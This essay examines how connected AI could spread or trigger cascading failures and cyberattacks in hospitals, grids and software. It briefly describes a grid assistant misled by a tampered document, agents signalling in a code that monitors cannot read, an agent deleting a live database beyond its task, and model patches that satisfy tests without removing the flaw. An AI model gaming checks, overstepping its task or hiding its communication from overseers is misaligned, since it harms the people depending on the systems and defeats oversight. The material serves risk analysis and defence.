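# Cascading failures and cybersecurity risk from connected AI in healthcare, government and software

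## What a cascade is and how AI can be part of one

In a cascading failure, one part of a system stops working, the parts that rely on it stop too, and the trouble can spread far from where it began. Engineers have studied such failures mostly in electricity grids, where the loss of a few lines occasionally grows into a large blackout. Hospitals, government offices and software companies face a similar problem because nearly all of them rely on programs, networks and data centres that others own.

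AI is now part of these connected systems. Hospitals use AI models to write clinical notes, public bodies use them to handle enquiries, and programmers use them to produce code. Some of these models work as AI agents, meaning they take actions through software tools, often over many steps. AI models have also become good at finding security flaws, which helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. In *SoK*, a survey from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue that the security of essential services has long depended on predictable machines, separate networks and decisions made at human speed, and that advanced AI disrupts all three.

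The worry behind such arguments is systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a system disables much of the rest. Whether AI raises that risk depends on how failures spread, and the main ways they spread can be seen in a single hospital.

### One hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient files in an electronic records system. The company behind that system rents most of its computers from a cloud provider, a firm that runs data centres for thousands of customers. The hospital's doctors also use an AI tool that listens to a consultation, drafts a note and files it in the patient's record. The tool's maker rents computers from the same cloud provider.

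A dependency is anything a service needs from another system to work. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a dependency first-order when the supplier serves the user directly and second-order when the supplier only supports another supplier. The hospital has a first-order dependency on the records system and a second-order dependency on the cloud provider. It may have no contract with the cloud provider, and its managers may not know the provider's name. Lewis and Petit also sort dependencies by what connects the two sides: goods such as electricity, data, a shared location, or the decisions of managers. A hospital with its own generator has dealt only with its dependency on electricity. The AI tool adds a dependency on data. If the records system comes to need the tool's output, for example to fill in billing codes, the tool and the records system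 depend on each other, which Lewis and Petit call an interdependency.

Suppose the cloud provider's data centre fails and the records system goes down as a result. The pharmacy can no longer see prescriptions, so patients wait for their medicines and cannot go home. Because the wards stay full, the emergency department starts to turn ambulances away. This is a cascade, a sequence in which one failure causes another, which may cause more.

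In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, model or flaw. For example, attackers might learn of a flaw in a remote-login program that forty hospitals use and break into all forty. This would look much like a cascade in the news, but no hospital's failure would have caused another's. Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* distinguishes a "cascading effect" from a "common cause failure". Its example of a shared weakness is a flaw in the widely used Citrix software, which the Dutch national cyber security centre had to warn many organisations about at the same time.

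The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Cutting the connections between the forty hospitals would not have prevented any of the failures, but using a mix of login programs would have spared some hospitals. A single incident can involve both kinds. When the cloud provider fails, the records system and the note-taking tool stop together because they share a supplier, and each stoppage can then set off its own cascade. Thapa and colleagues see the AI supply chain (the data, models, code libraries, cloud services and update channels behind an AI system) as a new source of shared dependence, because a compromise there can reach otherwise unconnected organisations. How often AI systems fail together depends on how correlated their failures are, which is calculated with a different formula from the one for cascades.

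### The simplest model of a cascade

The standard starting point for modeling a cascade is a branching process, first used to study family trees. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) applies this to power grids. Each failure is a "parent" that produces a random number of "children", independently of every other failure. The children become parents in turn, and the cascade ends when a generation has no members. How far the cascade spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

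Start with one failure. On average it causes R more, those cause R × R more, and so on. When R is below 1 the terms shrink and the sum is finite:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, counting the first. At R = 0.9 it is 10, and at R = 0.99 it is 100. The total rises much faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the average cascade, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. The same new piece of software could therefore be nearly harmless in one system and dangerous in another, so judging what AI adds requires some idea of how close R already was to 1.

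At R = 1 the formula breaks down. The cascade still dies out eventually, but its expected size is infinite. Above 1, there is in theory some chance that it never stops. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) derives the same 1/(1 − R) and notes that it assumes an infinite system. Real systems are finite, so a cascade with R above 1 stops when no components are left that can fail.

If the number of children follows the Poisson distribution, the usual choice for many unlikely and independent events, then at R = 0.9 about four in ten cascades end with the first failure. A minority of long cascades raises the average to 10. Years of small incidents are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from a large one.

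### Testing the model on a real grid

Some electricity companies keep long public records of how their failures spread, but hospitals don't. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) groups into cascades 10,942 automatic line outages that one North American utility logged over 14 years. It leaves out planned outages because the official grid definition of cascading is an "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements". An outage more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation of outages.

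This gave 6,687 cascades, of which 84% stopped at the first generation. Cascades that got past the first generation were more likely to continue, with 55% of all later generations leading to another, compared with 16% of first generations.

In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) found in the same data that the frequency of a cascade falls roughly with the cube of its number of generations, so a cascade twice as long is about eight times rarer. If every generation had the same 16% chance of producing another, fewer than one in ten million cascades would reach ten generations, but Dobson's fitted curve puts the figure at about one in two hundred. Long cascades are more common during storms, when 3.7% of cascades reach ten generations, compared with 0.4% at other times.

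So R is not a fixed property of a network. It rises as a cascade weakens what is left, and when the whole system is already under strain. These results come from one utility, and power lines fail partly because current from a lost line shifts onto the others, which has no exact counterpart in software. But assuming a constant R is probably a mistake there too, since an overworked hospital becomes more fragile when half its computers are down.

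### What the model leaves out, and what raises R

A branching process leaves out the layout of the network. Real networks are uneven, and failures do not always spread between neighbours. In 60% of the steps that Dobson and colleagues could trace, the next outage hit a different line that was not directly connected to the previous one. Digital services have similar hidden links. Klaver and Luiijf mention that electricity networks rely on precise time signals, a dependency that few people would think to include when mapping a network.

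Unevenness can also be reassuring, because it can mean that few sectors start cascades. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) analysed news reports of incidents and found that cascades between infrastructures were not rare, but that most stopped quickly and they followed a few one-way paths, mostly out of energy and telecommunications. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) used a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions and also found that fewer sectors drive cascades than many models suggest. News reports miss quiet failures, and both studies predate much of today's reliance on cloud services, so cascades may well start in more places now. Their general point that failures spread unevenly still seems right. A single average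 R doesn't show that a cloud provider's failure may stop hundreds of services while a note-taking tool's may stop none.

The model also leaves out human intervention. In practice, someone notices the fault and isolates it, restarts the server or tells the wards to switch to paper. Switching to paper is a downtime procedure, a way for staff to keep a service going when its computers are unavailable, and it can end a cascade that would continue in the model.

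To see what pushes R up, it helps to split it in two. R is roughly the number of systems that depend on the failed one, multiplied by the chance that each of them fails before somebody steps in. Suppose ten systems depend on the hospital's records, each with a 5% chance of going down when the records do. R is then 0.5 and the expected total is 2. (The figures are invented, and they assume that every system in the chain is placed like the records system.)

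New links raise the first factor. If the hospital connects four AI tools to the records, R becomes 0.7 and the expected total 3.3. Speed and missing fallbacks raise the second. A tool that acts in seconds can pass on a bad entry before anyone reads it, and a ward that no longer keeps paper forms has no backup. If such changes raise the chance from 5% to 9% for the original ten systems, R is 0.9 and the total is 10. Either change alone leaves R below 1, but together they raise it to 1.26, and the cascade can keep growing.

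Connecting two networks has a similar effect. If each has R = 0.5 when separate, and connecting them makes every failure in one also cause an average of 0.3 failures in the other, the combined R is 0.8 and the expected total number of failures rises from 2 to 5. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations of a standard test grid, which was closer to the critical point when they counted how different types of outage cause one another.

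AI does not have to raise R. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) describe cascades inside AI systems, where an error in the data or the model can reach the agent that acts on it. They propose checkpoints between components. A planning agent should accept a model's output only if it passes a check, and a doubtful output should go to a human or trigger a fallback. Such a checkpoint lowers the second factor, as would an AI monitor that spots a fault sooner than the night-shift staff do.

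### From the discovery of a flaw to its repair

Many first failures are accidents, but attackers cause some. Three terms help describe the timing of these attacks. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to break the software's security. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that fixes the flaw.

Suppose the hospital's records system has had a flaw in its login page since it went on sale. Criminals find the flaw on 1 March and have an exploit by 10 March. Any attack that uses the exploit in the next two days is a zero-day attack, because the defenders don't yet know about the flaw. On 12 March a researcher reports it to the company that makes the system, which publishes a patch on 20 March. The hospital installs the patch on 5 April.

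A system's exposure window is the time between when attackers can first use a flaw and when that system is patched. The hospital's window runs from 10 March to 5 April, or 26 days, while a clinic that installs the patch on 21 March has a window of 11 days for the same flaw. The idea goes back at least to Schneier (2000), in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*. Some writers measure from the public announcement instead, which is easier because criminals do not publish the date their exploit first worked, but this leaves out the days when defenders are most helpless. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* lists six stages, from the release of the flawed software to the release of the fix, and notes that they need not occur in that order.

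Publishing a patch can increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install it. An article in ACM Queue explains that an attacker can compare the software before and after the repair, find the flaw and build an exploit for it. Organisations remain vulnerable until they install the patch, so their security depends on doing so before an attacker has a working exploit.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives ordinary reasons why a hospital might wait 16 days to install a patch. Staff may need to test the patch, wait for a scheduled outage, or first update other programs that work with the patched one. For old software, the vendor may never issue a patch. Managers also fear, with some reason, that a patch will break something. Patching faster shortens the time a hospital is exposed but makes it more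 likely to cause its own outage. AI that pushes a hospital to patch faster can therefore contribute to a failure there, even if the hospital has never installed an AI product.

### Four roles for AI in an incident

A sentence that mentions both "AI" and "outage" can mean at least four things. The examples that follow are all invented.

AI causes a cascade when it triggers the first failure. For example, a company that stores records for thirty hospitals might tell an AI agent to clear out unused storage. If the agent deletes a live database instead, all thirty hospitals lose their files.

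AI is a path for a cascade when it passes on a failure that began elsewhere. For example, a drug-information supplier publishes a table with a wrong dose. An AI note-taking tool copies the dose into its drafts, busy doctors approve them, and the error reaches pharmacies and family doctors who never saw the table. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar case on a power grid, where an attacker causes the failure and an AI assistant is part of its path. The attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching step, a tired operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the bad information.

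AI's least visible role in a cascade is to put pressure on people to act quickly. For example, an AI model might find nine serious flaws in a remote-access program within a week. A hospital then installs nine patches in one night without its usual tests, and one of them cuts the connection to the laboratory. No AI system touched the hospital's computers, but staff rushed the patches because AI had found so many flaws so quickly.

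Finally, an AI tool can fail because a system it depends on fails. For example, a cloud provider goes down and the AI note-taking tool that runs on it stops. Doctors who have not typed a full note in two years take twice as long over each patient, and the clinics run three hours late.

AI can have several roles in one incident. If the agent had deleted the database that the note-taking tool also reads, AI would have both caused the failure and been disrupted by it.

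### What it takes to assign a role

Two pieces of evidence are needed to show that AI was part of a cascade. First, logs, an incident report or a reproduction of the fault must show every causal step from what the AI did, or what happened to it, to the next failure. Second, there must be a reason to think that the failure would have been smaller or absent without AI.

People often skip the second condition. In the case of the deleted database, the log shows the agent's command, so the chain is complete. But suppose that before the agent arrived, a simple script did the same cleanup every month, with the same broad permissions and no backup. Then the deletion would have happened eventually without the agent, and most of the blame belongs to the permissions. If instead the script had only ever touched folders on a fixed list, and the agent chose the database on its own, the case for AI as the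 cause is much stronger.

When AI is a casualty, the test is to compare the harm, rather than the outage, with and without it. The cloud provider would have failed with or without the note-taking tool, but the hospital may have lost more because its doctors had come to rely on the tool. If they went back to typing and the clinics ran on time, the tool was one of the systems that went down but did not add to the harm. Pressure is harder to establish than either of the other roles, because it requires showing that AI found the flaw, that this discovery set the date of the change, and that a slower change would have gone well. Organisations seldom publish what set the date, and they can rarely prove that a slower change would have gone well.

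Nuclear safety analysts have used a comparable test for years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* includes an event only if it meets four criteria: two or more components failed or would have failed on demand, they did so close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt, they shared a single cause and coupling mechanism, and the failures fell within boundaries set in advance. The coupling mechanism is whatever exposed all the components to the same cause, such as a common design or maintenance routine. Two pumps that fail on the same day do not qualify on timing alone. The procedure treats events separately when it is uncertain whether they shared a cause. AI's role in an outage should likewise be treated as unknown if the only evidence is that the outage came a week after a hospital installed an AI tool.

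## The case that AI makes large failures more likely

The case that AI makes large failures more likely combines two arguments. The first is that AI ties systems together more closely, so a failure spreads further. The second is that AI helps attackers break in more often, so more failures begin. Either argument could be right without the other. In the branching model, closer connection raises R, and attacks raise the number of first failures. A hundred first failures at R = 0.5 lead to about 200 failures in all. Doubling the first failures brings the total to about 400, and so does raising R to 0.75. Doing both brings it to about 800.

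### Accidents that nobody planned for

The argument that connection makes large failures more likely is older than today's AI. Its best-known version is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Perrow's account, a little moisture in an air line shut down the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on the backup pipes closed after maintenance, and a repair tag covered a light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open while another light made it appear shut. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Engineers had planned for most of these faults individually, but nobody had planned for them to happen together.

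Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It had complex interactions, in which parts affected one another in ways that its designers had not intended and its operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, so one step followed another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to stop and think. A university has only the first property, because its problems can usually wait, and a dam has only the second, because it is simple enough to understand. In a system with both, Perrow expected an occasional serious accident however careful the staff were. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

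The book makes two further points that are relevant to AI. Safety devices are themselves parts that can fail or mislead, so adding them can make a system harder to understand. The book also argues that tight coupling and complexity need opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling needs strict, rehearsed procedures because there is no time to improvise, while complexity needs staff on the spot who are free to investigate. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

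AI might increase both complexity and tight coupling. A language model can give different answers to similar questions, and its makers cannot test every case, so a system that contains one is harder to predict. If the model also acts in seconds, it removes slack, which tightens the coupling. Tight coupling roughly corresponds to the chance, in the branching model, that a dependent system fails before somebody steps in. Complexity has no counterpart in that model, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Perrow also accepted that most accidents are ordinary failures of a single part. His theory therefore gives a reason to expect some surprising accidents from AI, but it does not provide an estimate of how many.

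### Links between systems that used to be separate

Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, apply similar reasoning to farming, forestry and fishing, arguing that AI, together with sensors and robots, links domains that used to be separate. A farmer can decide when to water by looking at the soil. If an AI service makes that decision instead, using satellite images and weather feeds, a software fault or cyberattack can affect crops on every farm that uses the service. Galaz and colleagues also warn that a system tuned for efficiency may have lost the spare capacity that would help it survive a shock. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, make a related argument about environmental harm, which they trace mainly to AI's integration into infrastructure rather than its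 use of electricity and water.

Galaz and colleagues documented investment in these technologies, but they presented cascading failures as a possible risk and did not report any. Their claim that the technologies create new links is easier to accept than their claim that those links add to the danger. The added danger depends, for example, on whether a farmer can still water the field by hand when the service stops.

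*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of linked AI agents can go wrong. The agents may have the same goal but fail to coordinate, have different goals and come into conflict, or cooperate when people need them to compete. Conditions that make these failures worse include networks that pass errors along, feedback that magnifies small changes, and attacks that no single agent would detect.

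Testing each AI agent separately may not prevent a large failure, because one can occur even when every agent does what its owner asked. In a hypothetical example, forty hospitals use AI agents to buy supplies. A delivery is late, so a few agents order extra saline. The supplier's agent sees a surge in demand and starts to ration. The other hospitals' agents see the rationing and order more. Within an hour, the records show a shortage of saline, although the warehouse has plenty.

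Something like this happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The crash is good evidence that fast automated systems can destabilise one another, but only indirect evidence about AI in hospitals, because those programs were much simpler than today's agents. Hammond and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments with AI agents, but their descriptions of most of the large harms rest on expert judgement about systems that did not yet exist at that scale.

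### Five changes, and an electricity grid

Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and essential services, covering both connection and security. They sorted the risks into five "risk dynamics", or ways AI changes how a failure starts, spreads or ends. A source could count towards more than one dynamic.

| Risk dynamic | What AI changes | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | Attackers and defenders gain new abilities | 157 |
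| Infiltration pathways | Attackers can tamper with data, models or updates before an AI system goes into use | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | Failures travel through shared models, shared data and automated decisions | 23 |
| Control authority | The people formally in charge cannot check or stop the system in time | 40 |
| Response capacity | Organisations lack the staff, tools or plans to contain a failure | 35 |

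Their example of an attack on an electricity grid through a tampered document combines all five dynamics. In the first two, the attacker, perhaps working with AI, alters a model update or one of the sources that the control room's AI assistant consults, such as a manual or a supplier's advisory.

Control authority fails when the operator approves the unsafe switching step. Nothing breaks immediately, but the step may change protection settings or assumptions about what each power station will supply, and so strain neighbouring parts of the grid. The failure propagates as other tools reuse the false information. By the time the grid company notices, it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible, and neither has a plan for this kind of incident.

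The story is an illustration, and Thapa and colleagues do not report that it has happened. It is fairly modest, since it requires no rogue AI, only a trusted adviser with a bad source. A forged paper manual could have started the same sequence, but an AI assistant can spread the forged page further by showing it to anyone who asks a relevant question.

Only about a tenth of the 226 sources Thapa and colleagues count deal with cross-system propagation, which the connection argument most depends on. They call this evidence sparse because such cascades are difficult to observe. That may be right, but the evidence would also be sparse if such cascades were rare. Their literature search ended in January 2026, so it misses most of this year's incidents.

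They make two more specific claims about how failures spread. First, AI systems meant to protect a network can amplify a disturbance instead, for example when two of them keep reacting to each other, which recalls Perrow's point about safety devices. Second, physical failures spread over hours, leaving operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI may spread as fast as the software runs. This contrast seems exaggerated for electricity, since automatic equipment already disconnects lines within seconds. It is more convincing for hospitals, where until recently a person read most entries before anyone acted on them.

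### A grid run by AI agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical electricity grid with far more AI than today's. Homes with solar panels buy and sell electricity, and software agents in each home manage the heating, appliances and battery. A "virtual power plant" pools many homes and trades on their behalf, while other agents forecast demand and relieve overloaded lines across the country. The study assumes that these agents have joined the human operators who run grid control rooms today.

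1. Each agent pursues its own task and keeps learning, and nothing coordinates them all.
2. Because each agent sees only part of the grid, the agents learn to signal to one another in a code that they develop themselves.
3. The code is efficient, but people cannot read it. Engineers cannot tell why the agents did something, and security software that looks for unusual messages struggles because the code keeps changing.
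4. The agents coordinate well in familiar conditions and badly in unfamiliar ones.
5. An attacker works out enough of the code to send false signals. (An internal fault could have the same effect.)
6. The agents stop cooperating, and the system starts to work against its own purpose.
7. Failures spread through the grid and the communication networks tied to it, and the blackout reaches hospitals and transport. Repairs take longer because nobody can read the messages that led to it.

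There is some evidence for the first and last steps of this chain. Agents have developed their own codes in experiments, and Darius and colleagues cite a method in which agents chose when to communicate and sent up to 30–40% fewer messages without harming voltage stability. For the last step, they cite the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, which cut power to about 225,000 households, and the 2003 blackout in Italy, where power and communication failures made each other worse. Neither blackout involved AI agents of this kind. For the steps in between, they cite laboratory attacks on cooperating agents but no case from a working grid.

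The second step looks the easiest to prevent. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that designers have often given such agents fixed message formats, and a grid company could require formats that its engineers can read. The company would lose some efficiency, and whether companies would accept that loss depends more on their incentives than on AI.

Another scenario in the study is more plausible because it doesn't depend on secret code. A favourable weather forecast prompts several trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Other agents and human traders that follow price trends buy too, the trade press reports the rise, and the reports bring in more buyers. Eventually a shock, such as a power station failing, makes the price collapse. Darius and colleagues call this herding, and they cite research that found it among participants in energy markets during the global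 financial crisis and COVID-19. They suppose only that a short spell of imitation could do damage. The scenario still needs an explanation of how a price crash would lead to a blackout.

### Why attackers might gain more than defenders

The security argument starts from the premise that AI has made software flaws easy to find. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Easier discovery alone does not favour attackers, because defenders can search their own software in the same way and may find a flaw first. The argument therefore also needs premises about why this ability helps attackers more than defenders.

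One premise is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws, and its makers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all 50 is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%, so an attacker who searches thoroughly will very probably find one they missed. At 99% per flaw, the chance of fixing them all rises to about 61%. These figures are invented and treat the flaws as independent. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the first break-in. An attacker who gets into one program may need several more flaws to reach anything important.

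Attackers can also skip work that slows defenders down. A hospital has to test a patch before installing it, but an attacker whose exploit crashes one target can try the next. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, a company that pays outside researchers to report flaws, warned of this in April in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026). Ellis describes an attacker who sets AI to write, test and launch exploits against tens of thousands of targets and leaves it running, with no need for approval from a change committee or a budget for next year. In late August, AI agents broke into 395 organisations in an attack that worked much as Ellis had described. Thapa and colleagues also conclude that attackers can use AI opportunistically, while those who protect essential services have to show that their tools are timely, explainable and seldom wrong.

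A third premise is that a published patch reveals the flaw it repairs, and that AI makes it easier for attackers to take advantage of this. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe a Google report which found that criminals now use language models and AI agents to work backwards from patches to flaws. Amazon's head of security, CJ Moses, has also written that AI makes it cheaper to turn a patch into a working exploit. Ezra and Zhang (2026) quote him in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, but his point agrees with Google's. This premise has the most direct support of all, because it rests on what attackers are doing. Customers who are slowest to install the patch face the greatest danger.

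Some owners are very slow to update their computers. Ellis mentions an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, released in 2001, because one of its programs depends on something older than the iPhone. Even if AI helps a software company write fixes, they don't protect a machine whose owner can't install them. Bruce Schneier's *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026) extends the worry to loopholes in tax law and finance. If AI finds those as easily as it finds software flaws, a parliament may have to change the law before they can be closed.

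Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI makes attacks much easier to launch and is "not quite as good" at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. If so, defenders would lag behind attackers even without committees and old computers.

The best test of this so far covers only repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information, and whether the model had one attempt, could use a checker, or could explore freely. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and few patches succeeded. The models often blocked some routes and left others open, or added a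 check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Some patches changed the program's behaviour in small ways, which is how a repair can start a cascade.

These results are some evidence for Cappos's claim, but they don't establish it. Mierczuk and colleagues, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, chose six hard flaws, and both models now have stronger successors. To compare repair with attack, someone would have to ask one model for both an exploit and a patch for the same flaws.

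Saxe (2026) points out in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that many flaws depend on what people want a program to do, which may help explain why repair is harder than attack. For example, a receptionist's access to psychiatric notes could be a serious breach in one clinic and necessary for making appointments in another, and the code alone cannot show which. Modern programs also run across several organisations that do not share their code, so no one can check the whole. Better models will not remove either obstacle, though an AI system could ask the clinic what it wants. Attackers don't need to know what the clinic wants, because they can use any access that helps them.

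### What would show that the arguments are right

If AI makes failures spread further, investigators should begin to find cascades that passed through an AI system and would have stopped without it. One such case would show that this can happen, but not that it matters much. Better evidence would come from comparing similar hospitals that adopted AI at different speeds. Among the faster adopters, a larger share of small failures should lead to a second failure in another system, and cascades should more often spread between organisations that were not previously connected. To support Perrow's version, some of the incidents should also have no single fault that explains the outcome.

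It would take many years without a large disaster to refute the argument. If large cascades happened at random at an average of 0.3 a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be 5%. Ten years without one would therefore rule out only rates above roughly one every three years, at the usual 95% confidence level. Short chains of two or three failures are much more common than large cascades, so a change should be detectable in them first, if someone records them.

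The security argument holds only if exploits speed up more than patch installation does, especially in places that run old software. Otherwise, the exposure window (the time between an exploit's arrival and the patch's installation) does not grow. For example, if exploits arrive ten days sooner and patches reach hospitals twelve days sooner, the window shrinks by two days even though attackers are faster.

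Attackers' advantage may last only a few years if each new model that searches the same program finds fewer serious flaws than the last. It could last longer if programmers add new flaws as fast as AI removes old ones. More break-ins do not necessarily mean larger failures, however. A thousand small data thefts would be a serious crime wave, but a systemic failure would require attacks that disable many organisations at once through a shared flaw, or that stop a supplier whose customers cannot work without it.

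## The case that the causes are old and AI helps to repair them

People who doubt that AI makes large failures more likely usually make four arguments. Large digital failures are older than today's AI and have familiar causes. Organisations adopt new technology slowly and keep staff and fallbacks in place when they do. The makers of a program can search it for flaws before attackers do. And old code contains a limited number of flaws, so the current surge in repairs should eventually subside. In the branching model, slow adoption and good fallbacks would keep R low, and software with fewer flaws would reduce the number of first failures.

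### Large failures before AI

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. It sent the update to thousands of organisations without trying it on a few first. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which copied itself from computer to computer, locked machines in hospitals across England. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed the patch. These failures came from dependence on one supplier, an untested update and unpatched computers, not from AI.

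Engineers also have an old explanation for how such failures grow. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb, who called the November outages "a decades-old phenomenon" and compared them to a junction where the traffic light has stopped working. Cars back up, drivers turn into side streets, and soon nothing in the area moves. Servers can fail in a similar way. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity, two can stop and the other eight can still handle the load by running at full capacity. If a third stops, the load is 114% of what the remaining seven can handle. They slow down, and users who click again add to the load.

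This history shows that large failures can happen without AI, but AI can still make them more frequent by making an old cause more common. As Forlini reports in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, says that security staff cannot always test every update fully because there are now so many. Walker adds that engineers write code so much faster with AI that the people who review it may not keep up. A defender of the view that the causes are old could rightly reply that the same remedies still work, since trying each update on a few machines first would limit the damage whatever caused the rush. But this reply concedes that AI may have made failures more frequent.

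### Slow adoption and human control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. Such changes are slow because someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. When they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

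Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to keep control of the AI they do adopt. They suggest ordinary engineering measures, such as giving an AI tool access only to what its task requires, letting staff undo what it does, and adding a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit. Regulators added breakers of this kind to share trading after the 2010 crash. Each of these measures would lower the chance that one failure causes another. Control need not mean that a person approves every action, which Narayanan and Kapoor think soon becomes a formality. They think companies have a commercial reason to use such measures, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They allow for exceptions, such as a single company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device, and they leave out military AI.

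Narayanan and Kapoor explain why hospitals are slow to trust complex models with the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, built by the hospital records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness showed.

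Their figures on general use are out of date. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Software has since become a clear exception to slow adoption. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, attributes most of this year's flood of reported flaws to AI search, as Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Hospitals may still be slow to let AI diagnose patients but quick to use it for tasks that look minor. A note-taking tool seems safe because a doctor signs each note. But if billing and the pharmacy come to rely on those notes, the tool becomes essential even though nobody decided that it should be.

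Hospitals' slow adoption of AI does not slow attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They explain that slow adoption was their argument about jobs, and that whether AI makes attacks worse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They do not expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This would include AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and rewards for people who report security flaws in organizations outside the technology industry. They concede that the US government has so far done little of this. Their argument therefore gives some reason to expect that AI accidents will stay manageable, but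 its case on attacks depends on investment that has mostly not happened.

### Defenders who search their own code

An attacker needs only one flaw, but this advantage shrinks as defenders search more thoroughly. In the earlier example of a program with 50 serious flaws, if the chance of fixing each flaw rises from 95% to 99.9%, the chance of fixing all of them rises from 8% to 95%.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes AI has brought such completeness within reach. Its engineers fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why this should favour defenders in the end. An attacker could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw, but Mozilla could not do the same for every part of the browser. If a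 model can cheaply find whatever an expert can, that work no longer gives the attacker an advantage. Mozilla's engineers had not come across any type of flaw that people could find but the model couldn't.

Fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs to make it fail, are a precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

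That access often includes the source code, the human-readable text of a program. There is little data on how much this helps. Aikido's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity risks*, which draws on 1,000 AI-run break-in tests, reports that tests with full source code found seven times as many critical problems as tests with partial knowledge. Aikido sells security products, so its figure needs an independent check. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the code too. A hospital seldom has the source code of its records system, so it has to wait for the supplier to search for problems.

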